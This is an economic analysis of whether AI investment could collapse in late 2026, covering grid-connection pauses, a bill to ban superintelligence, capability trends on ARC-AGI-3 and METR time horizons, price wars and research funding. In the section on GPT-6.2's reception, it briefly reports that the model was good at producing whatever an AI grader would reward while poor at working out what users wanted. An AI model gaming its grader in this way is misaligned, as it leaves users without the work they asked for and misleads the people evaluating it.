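A shortage of 4 per cent would raise the price of compute by about 4 per cent if customers respond as Ramp's did in October. Some of those customers would have increased their use even without lower prices, so their true sensitivity to price may be lower. If it is half as high, the price would rise by about 8 per cent. Both increases are much smaller than the 21 per cent fall in token prices in a single month.

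Companies can also build elsewhere. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said the day after the vote that every hyperscaler was considering sites outside the United States. Building abroad reduces the shortage but takes time, and other countries may not have enough spare electricity.

The new terms for grid connections could outlast the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large data centres to commit to paying for electricity for 14 years and to put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Such rules make overbuilding less likely by discouraging speculative projects. But Morning Energy found that most of the contracts it compared charge for 70 to 90 per cent of the agreed electricity, even if the customer uses less. An owner whose tenants left would still have to pay, which could make a bust more painful.

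### Why investors were frightened anyway

On 4 November, the day after the US midterms, Microsoft's and Amazon's shares each rose by more than 6 per cent, while CoreWeave's fell by about 10 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *US midterms could fuel AI trade*. James Sullivan of JPMorgan explained that limits on construction make existing data centres more valuable. That should have helped CoreWeave, which also owns data centres, but it has to keep borrowing to grow. Its lenders were already worried, and insuring $100 of its debt against default cost more than $11 a year.

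CoreWeave and two similar companies, Nebius and Iren, had each lost at least 30 per cent of their market value in October, before the vote. Nebius's chief executive was already describing some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". The vote therefore worsened these companies' existing problems, as their lenders had lost confidence for other reasons.

Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that local opposition could be good for Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because it would force them and their rivals to spend less. Investors seemed to agree on 4 November, but shares in all three fell the next day, along with the chipmakers'. Besides the vote, IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) blames rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm.

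Ives still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought their spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. That would be too early for suppliers that have expanded in expectation of a longer boom.

### Slowdowns chosen by developers

Developers could also reduce investment by deciding to slow down. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and slower development after alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other leaders quickly supported him. On Monday morning, Nvidia fell by more than 3 per cent and AMD, Intel and Marvell by 5 to 6 per cent. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 1 to 2 per cent, while Amazon fell slightly (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

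Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought a slowdown would let hyperscalers stop building and earn money from what they already had. Amazon's cash flow had surged after it stopped adding warehouses at the end of the pandemic. Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that Monday, which probably hurt chipmakers, but that doesn't explain why shares in three of the biggest chip buyers rose.

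A long pause in training could stop chip orders even if AI use didn't fall. Suppose cloud companies own 100 units of computing equipment and use half to train new models and half to serve customers. Training then stops for a year, while customers' use of existing models grows by 60 per cent, so serving them takes 80 units instead of 50. If 20 old units wear out that year, the companies still have the 80 they need and order nothing.

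Nobody has agreed to such a pause. Luria doubted in September that the labs were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. Ives expected other developers to use any delay at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. They would then buy much of the compute that those two companies didn't.

On 30 November Anthropic went further by announcing that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is unlikely to affect chip orders much, because companies order chips far in advance. Anthropic had also been paying high prices for extra capacity, so it can use some of the spare compute to serve customers. Its shares were still well above their listing price three days later, so the delay evidently didn't cause a panic among its own investors.

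### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need the agency's approval to release advanced models. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

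The bill could also affect models already on sale. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A strict regulator might decide that some current models meet that definition and order their developers to destroy them. Of the measures discussed here, only this one could plausibly cause a demand collapse by itself. A narrower reading would not affect today's products and would mainly reduce demand for training compute.

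The bill has very little chance of becoming law in the next two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and the bill's sponsors had said it should be a top priority if that happened. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump would almost certainly veto this one. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

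Investors have to look beyond Trump's presidency, because most of OpenAI's five-year contract with Oracle falls after he leaves office in January 2029. A serious accident could also change many votes quickly.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Orders for new American reactors had fallen sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people assume ended the industry's growth. Electricity companies ordered more than 40 reactors in 1973, only four in 1975 and two in 1978. They ordered no more for decades after one of the plant's reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979.

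Economic problems explain much of that earlier fall. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year until 1973, and companies had ordered enough reactors to meet demand if that growth continued, a mistake similar to that of the telecoms carriers. Growth then dropped to about 3 per cent. Reactors were also costing far more than planned, and high interest rates made every delay expensive. Companies cancelled dozens of orders before the accident.

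Regulation, as well as economics, contributed to the decline even before 1979. A 1971 court ruling forced the government to examine the environmental effects of new reactors more carefully, and safety rules multiplied during the decade. Historians and economists still disagree about how much these rules raised costs, compared with inflation and poor management.

The accident made things worse. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded changes to reactors still under construction, while their owners went on paying interest. Companies cancelled about 50 more reactors between 1980 and 1984, and suppliers of new reactors lost almost all their American business. Yet the country's nuclear power stations more than doubled their output between 1979 and 1990, because many reactors ordered in the boom were finished.

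AI investment could follow a similar path. Projects that have not started are the most exposed to new rules, and lenders had already become wary of some of their owners. Data centres have an advantage over reactors because companies can finish them in a few years and can build them in other countries, but their equipment loses value much faster. Morning Energy estimates that a data centre which has its chips but can't open costs its owner between $8.4 million and $14.7 million a year per megawatt. Before construction, the owner has usually spent less than $1 million per megawatt. A pause therefore does far less damage to projects at the planning stage than to those nearly finished, and most of the American pauses apply only to projects still waiting for approval.

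The nuclear case also suggests that regulation alone rarely starts a decline while customers are eager to buy and lenders are willing to lend. Governments were the main customers for AI at the time of the ALPAC and Lighthill reviews, so they could end projects themselves. To have the same effect today, they would have to stop other customers from buying AI.

### Could rules increase demand?

Clear rules can also make people more willing to buy something whose quality they can't judge for themselves. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. The government began to insure deposits in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Many of the weakest banks had already closed, but insurance also gave customers a reason to put their money back.

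A hospital considering buying an AI system has a similar problem, because it can't easily check how often the system will make dangerous mistakes. It might buy one that a regulator had tested, or one whose developer was legally responsible for errors. The developer would probably charge more, but the hospital would know what it was risking. Developers' promises to cover copyright claims already work in much the same way.

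Clear conditions can help with data centres too. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about governors who set conditions than about those who impose pauses, because a developer can pay for grid upgrades or change its cooling system and carry on. Residents who know that a data centre won't raise their electricity bills may also be less likely to vote against it.

There is little evidence so far that AI rules have increased sales. American firms have adopted AI quickly with few federal rules, and those that hesitate often do so because they doubt the returns. Rules also have to be consistent before anyone can rely on them. State legislators introduced 445 bills on data centres and other large users of electricity in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 57 in all of 2024. A developer choosing a site for 2028 can't yet know which of them will apply.

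## Could a stall in technical progress cause a collapse?

In late 2026, the best models were still improving quickly, though more on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended work. If progress stopped, most customers would probably keep using AI, but they would have fewer reasons to spend more on it, and cheaper rivals could catch up with the leading developers. Competition can push prices down even without a stall, as it did in 2026.

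### What a stall would look like

A stall would be a year or more in which the best available models barely got better at work that customers pay for. A test can reveal a stall only while there is room for higher scores, because once models score 100 per cent, their scores can't rise even if the models keep improving.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, almost reached that point within six months. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The scoring formula squares the ratio of a good human player's action count to the model's, so a model that needs 100 actions where the person needs 10 scores 1 per cent. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments,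 while the best model scored 0.37 per cent.

The later scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* and Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| 2026 | Best model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
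|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next, whereas the standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. Some of the July jump may come from training on similar puzzles, since Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. On a private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as two other recent models. But training on puzzles can't easily explain the progress in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent.

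METR's "time horizon" is closer to what customers pay for. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task that it completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon at about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

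The task lengths are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. However, a stall would show up in the growth rate, which is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, though a systematic error could make the lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

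Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own help with research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending could explain much of it, which would make progress more vulnerable to an investment bust.

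### Slower progress on open-ended work

Developers have made many of their recent gains through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This works well when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much programming, but less well when people disagree about what counts as success or need months to find out whether an attempt succeeded, as with choosing a new research direction.

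*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

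AI companies' own research has found similar results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

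The writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores would put the figure at several hours. Naam also finds that the length of tasks agents can handle at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than those estimates imply. His figures include an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and an 80 per cent success rate is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. Even so, they are a good reason not to expect AI to take over week-long projects in ordinary offices soon. They are not evidence of a stall, because the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

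### No new uses

A stall could reduce growth by leaving agents slightly too unreliable for some kinds of work. Suppose a task takes an employee three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the employee has to do the task by hand. The agent then saves time only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. With a 23 per cent success rate, the employee spends an average of 3.3 hours per task, so using the agent wastes time even if it is free. At 46 per cent, the average falls to 2.6 hours, and the company has a reason to pay for the agent.

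Many kinds of work could pass such a threshold in a year of fast progress, and each would bring new spending. If models stopped improving, tasks below the threshold would stay there, and growth would have to come from companies that were slow to adopt AI for work it can already do. That growth could last several years, since only a quarter of American firms use AI at all, but the slow adopters mostly spend little. Software companies spend the most, and their spending rose sharply after coding agents improved in late 2025, but they would be the first to run out of new uses.

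If larger training runs no longer produced better models, developers would have little reason to pay for them. Chip orders could then fall before customers noticed anything, as they could in a long pause in training.

Investors might also react early, because many of them follow METR's chart closely. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes developers spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising, and says it is only a slight exaggeration that the chart is "holding up the global stock market". Nvidia's shares, however, fell by 14 per cent on 20 November 2026, the same day METR published its update with the trend intact, which casts doubt on this. A stall would probably frighten investors, but good progress has not been enough to reassure them.

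### Rivals catch up

A developer can charge more than its rivals while its models are better. If the leader stops improving, a rival six months behind can catch up in about six months, and customers then have little reason to pay the leader's higher price. Lisp machines lost their advantage over cheaper workstations in this way in the 1980s. Companies that publish their models' parameters are especially dangerous competitors because other firms can run the same models and compete on price.

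Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the frontier. It scored 57 on an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. It was further behind in mathematics and cybersecurity, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes as a possible sign of distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic and American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. If they are right, K3 could not have come so close without the frontier models, but similar models could still catch up if the frontier stopped advancing.

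Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models cost about the same per completed task, presumably because K3 used more tokens. K3's licence also limits competition. Hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to the model, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The sharpest reaction was in the shares of other Chinese developers. On the day of K3's release, Zhipu's fell by 28 per cent and MiniMax's by 16 per cent, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*.

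American developers cut their prices soon afterwards. On 30 July OpenAI reduced the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* links the cut to Chinese competition and customers' worries about their bills. By OpenAI's own comparison, Luna would have been worse value than a DeepSeek model without the cut. Food-delivery company DoorDash and home-rental company Airbnb had started using Chinese models, according to Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*.

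The table shows how list prices changed in about three months. Each cell gives the price in dollars per million tokens of input, output and cached text. The figures come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Product line | June or July 2026 | End of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 | −90% / −92% / −90% |
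| OpenAI Sol (mid-sized) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 | −60% / −67% / −80% |
| Claude Opus | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 | −20% / −20% / −60% |
| Claude Fable (largest) | 10 / 50 / 1.00 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 / −75% |

Cached text is the part of a conversation that the developer has already processed and stored. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so Woolf estimates that cached text makes up 96 to 99 per cent of the agent's cost. Fable therefore became about 70 per cent cheaper for programmers even though its main prices didn't change.

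Some of these cuts reflect lower costs. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited more efficient ways of running its models. If costs fall as fast as prices, a developer can keep its profit margin even as its revenue falls. But in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian of Ramp said the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. He thinks optimistic investors wrongly assume that better models will always cost more.

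Developers can charge high prices for new models, but not for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price, and Woolf found it about as good. A developer in this position has to keep releasing better models just to stop its average price from falling.

Customers of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and sells access to AI models, were paying 57 per cent less per token in October than in April, yet their total spending had risen. Woolf attributes this to models improving faster than their prices have fallen. If so, a stall could reduce developers' revenue, because prices could keep falling without any improvement to attract extra use. After a 60 per cent price cut, a developer needs two and a half times as much use to earn the same revenue. Such an increase seems unlikely if models could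 do nothing new, and total spending on Ramp has already almost stopped growing.

### GPT-6.2's poor reception

Judging by GPT-6.2, developers can have trouble selling a model even when progress has not stalled. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, and it got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and set records in tests of robotics and professional work. Some people with very hard problems were delighted, including one who used it to finish a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5.

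Most of the reactions Zvi collected were negative. He describes the model as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. Every, a media and software company with a staff of 30, tested the model on its own work and reported that "no one on our team loved" it. The company found that the model wrote worse than its predecessor and stopped too early when building software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

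These complaints are consistent with the gap between checkable and open-ended work. A company can train a model to solve a puzzle by rewarding correct solutions, but it's much harder to write a test for whether an email has the right tone. If developers keep improving what they can measure, test scores could keep rising for years while ordinary users see little difference, which for them would amount to a stall.

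It is less clear whether the model's reception hurt revenue, because revenue had stopped growing before the launch. According to Gupta, OpenAI's correction of its billing error meant that subscribers would reach their usage limits 40 per cent faster with Astra, the larger version, so some may now pay for more usage. Hindustan Times reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected, which suggests a broader cause than programmers' dislike of one model.

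GPT-6, by contrast, brought a surge in sales after its September launch. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, so customers were evidently responding to something the test doesn't measure. A single launch is also a poor guide to later demand, since OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly in the year after GPT-5 disappointed users.

Better models can reduce spending. One user quoted by Zvi tries each problem on Sol, the cheaper version of GPT-6.2, and turns to Astra only when Sol fails. He now needs Astra less often because Sol has improved. If many customers work this way, progress in cheaper models reduces sales of more expensive ones. Developers would gain only if customers also found more problems worth giving to AI.

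### Self-driving cars, 2016 to 2026

Self-driving cars show what can happen when a technology improves more slowly than its developers promised. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Tesla planned to demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by the end of 2017. All three companies missed these dates.

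Self-driving cars improved, but the hardest problems remained. A car that handles 99.9 per cent of situations correctly still needs a driver for the rest, so its owner still has to pay the driver's wages. Their developers therefore had almost no revenue during years of technical progress, and they depended on carmakers and investors who had expected faster results.

Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later became a partner. Argo began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in May 2022. Five months later it closed because its owners would no longer fund it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. Ford moved its money into systems that help a human driver, which it could sell sooner.

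General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and planned to launch a large robotaxi service in 2019. Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco by 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended its permits, and regulators accused Cruise of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The accident makes Cruise a less clear case of slow progress than Argo, but General Motors also cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

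That competition came mainly from Alphabet's Waymo, which had also disappointed investors. Morgan Stanley analysts valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, but its first outside investors reportedly valued it at about $30 billion in 2020. Alphabet could afford to keep funding it. Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

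Self-driving technology survived the loss of confidence, but many of its backers had left before it began to earn money. A similar delay in AI would be hardest on companies that need new funding every year, such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. Alphabet and Microsoft could wait, as Alphabet did with Waymo. The comparison is limited because AI developers already have many paying customers. An AI model that fails at half of its tasks can still be useful if someone checks its work, whereas a driverless taxi has to be reliable from the start.

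### Would people keep buying AI that had stopped improving?

Useful products often sell well for decades with little improvement, and AI would probably do the same. Companies that use it to write code or answer customers' questions would not go back to their old methods just because next year's model was no better. AI developers are also in a stronger position than Symbolics was, because they earn most of their revenue from continuing use rather than from selling new machines.

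A stall alone is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden fall in use. It could still ruin companies that have already paid for growth. OpenAI, for example, could not pay for the computing capacity it has ordered if its sales merely held steady.

Developers could save a great deal by training fewer models, but only if they could get out of their contracts for compute. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year and has contracts for $90 million of compute, of which it uses $40 million to serve customers and $50 million for training. Progress stops, rivals catch up, and it has to halve its prices. Customers respond by using 50 per cent more, so its revenue falls to $75 million and serving them takes $60 million of compute. If the developer could stop training and pay only for the compute it used, it would have $15 million left over. If it still had to pay for all $90 million, it would lose $15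 million even though demand had grown.

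## Would an investment bust also stop AI research?

An investment bust would slow AI research, perhaps by a lot, but would not stop it. The companies that train the largest models would have to cut the most, because they spend billions of dollars a year on experiments and some of them still depend on investors' money. Universities and profitable technology companies could carry on, as they did after the telecoms crash of 2001. But they could not afford the frontier developers' most expensive work, so a bust would do more damage to progress at the frontier than to the number of researchers or papers.

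### Who pays for AI research?

Universities write most AI papers, but according to a United Nations University summary of Stanford's index, over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025 came from industry.

OpenAI depends heavily on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so customers covered less than 40 per cent of its spending. Anthropic is closer to covering its own costs. Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could therefore fund research at the present level for some time without new investors, if it did not also have to pay for the computing capacity it has on order. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that the company's five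 largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Hyperscalers pay for their own laboratories out of profits and also support independent ones. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If these two companies had to save money, research could shrink at Anthropic as well as in their own laboratories.

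Lenders have become important too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan from investors to buy Google chips for Anthropic to lease. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5 per cent on the portion without a guarantee, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. But it reached that view before AI shares fell, and this kind of loan works only while suppliers are willing to guarantee their customers' debts.

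Public money is less sensitive to share prices, but it is also at risk. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic computer science in American universities, has about $8.75 billion for all its subjects in the 2026 financial year. President Trump has asked Congress to cut that to $4 billion in 2027, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Congress largely rejected a similar request for 2026, but Scientific American reports that lawmakers have complained of nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. University research could therefore shrink during an investment bust for unrelated reasons.

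Private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Quartz notes that the comparison leaves out a great deal of Chinese state money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so their sales can't fund research on an American scale.

### The cost of a frontier model

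Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $490 million. The most expensive training run to date cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

These figures cover only the final run, which produces the model that customers use. Before that run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with the cost of this earlier work at three companies, using press reports for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

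| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. Nearly half of MiniMax's share depends on a guess about one video model, and without that model it would be about 12 per cent. But all three companies clearly spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

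Anthropic still uses most of its compute for research, even though its sales have grown enormously. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, or 66 per cent, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most 27 per cent on serving paying customers.

A developer short of money could therefore save far more by cutting experiments than by cancelling its next model. It would probably keep releasing models for a while, because it would already have done the experiments behind them. The damage would appear a year or two later, when the developer ran out of tested ideas.

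### Who would cut first?

Start-ups with no revenue would probably cut research first, because they depend entirely on funding rounds. OpenAI would also come under pressure early, because it needs new money every year. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could keep their researchers and build fewer data centres, which would save them much more than laying off researchers.

A collapse in demand could at first give researchers more compute if the developer has fixed contracts for it and can still pay its bills. Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier fails to deliver. The main exception is its contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which it can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If customers suddenly bought less, Anthropic could move some of the spare capacity to research.

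SpaceX built data centres for its own models but now rents some of the capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A developer that needs cash may earn more by renting out its computers than by using them for its own research.

### How much would slower growth in compute delay progress?

The most explicit forecast comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. This gives:

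growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

The parameter γ measures how much a model's time horizon grows with extra compute. Its estimated value is about 0.45, so 1 per cent more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent.

Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also use compute, but good ideas become harder to find as they use up the easy ones. Under these assumptions, efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. Both terms in the brackets then depend on compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon eventually halves too.

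To check the relationship, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same training methods, so their differences should come mostly from compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, and one value of γ explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared. But the gains shrank slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

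They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The forecast's dates are already outdated. It started from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, which would have taken GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 to a 40-hour week in about October 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours more than a year earlier than that, and the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. If progress still depended on compute as it did before 2025, this pace would require research compute to grow about tenfold each year. But OpenAI planned to spend only about three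 times as much on all its compute in 2026 as in 2025, and cheaper chips probably won't make up the whole difference.

Something besides compute has probably sped up progress, and METR attributes this to AI's help with research. The forecast leaves that help out because it assumes that a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, never holds back progress. If METR is right, a laboratory could still improve its models quickly if its compute grew more slowly. But AI assistants also need compute. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, so a company that had to economise might ration them.

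The proportional rule is still useful for judging the size of a delay. A month-long task is about four times as long as a week-long one, or two doublings. Two doublings take about seven months at the current pace, and would take about fourteen if the growth rate halved. A version of the model that counts human researchers separately gives almost the same answer, with progress slowing by 45 per cent instead of 50. The result is more sensitive to diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as models grew, the delay to week-long tasks in their forecast rose from two years to seven.

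A severe bust would cut the growth of compute by more than half. If companies bought only enough chips to replace old ones, compute for research might not grow at all. Researchers could still find better methods with the machines they had. By the same paper's estimate, new methods have let each unit of compute do about 3.5 times as much every year, though the margin of error runs from about 2 to 37 times. In the model, that rate of improvement would gradually fall towards zero, so progress would fade over several years instead of stopping when the boom ended.

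### Bell Labs and Google after 2001

Research at telecoms companies suffered badly in the crash of 2001. Lucent owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. In 1999 Bell Labs had 30,000 employees, including 1,000 who did long-term research. A few years later it had 10,000, including 500 long-term researchers, according to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. Not all of the departed staff lost their jobs in the crash, because Lucent had moved some of them into separate companies.

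Lucent cut its research and development budget by 34 per cent in its 2002 financial year, to $2.3 billion. Sales fell even faster, so the budget's share of revenue rose from 16 to 19 per cent. The company was evidently trying to protect research but could not avoid cutting it.

Basic science at Bell Labs had been shrinking for longer. The government broke up its former owner, AT&T, in 1984, which ended the monopoly profits that had paid for long-term work. Bell Labs' physical sciences team had 300 to 400 people in the late 1970s, about 110 a few years before the crash, and about 60 by October 2001, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*. By 2008 only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008). Richart Slusher, who worked there for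 41 years, recalled in Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008) that for 30 of them the rule was "Do good physics". Afterwards managers wanted to know whether the physics could help the company.

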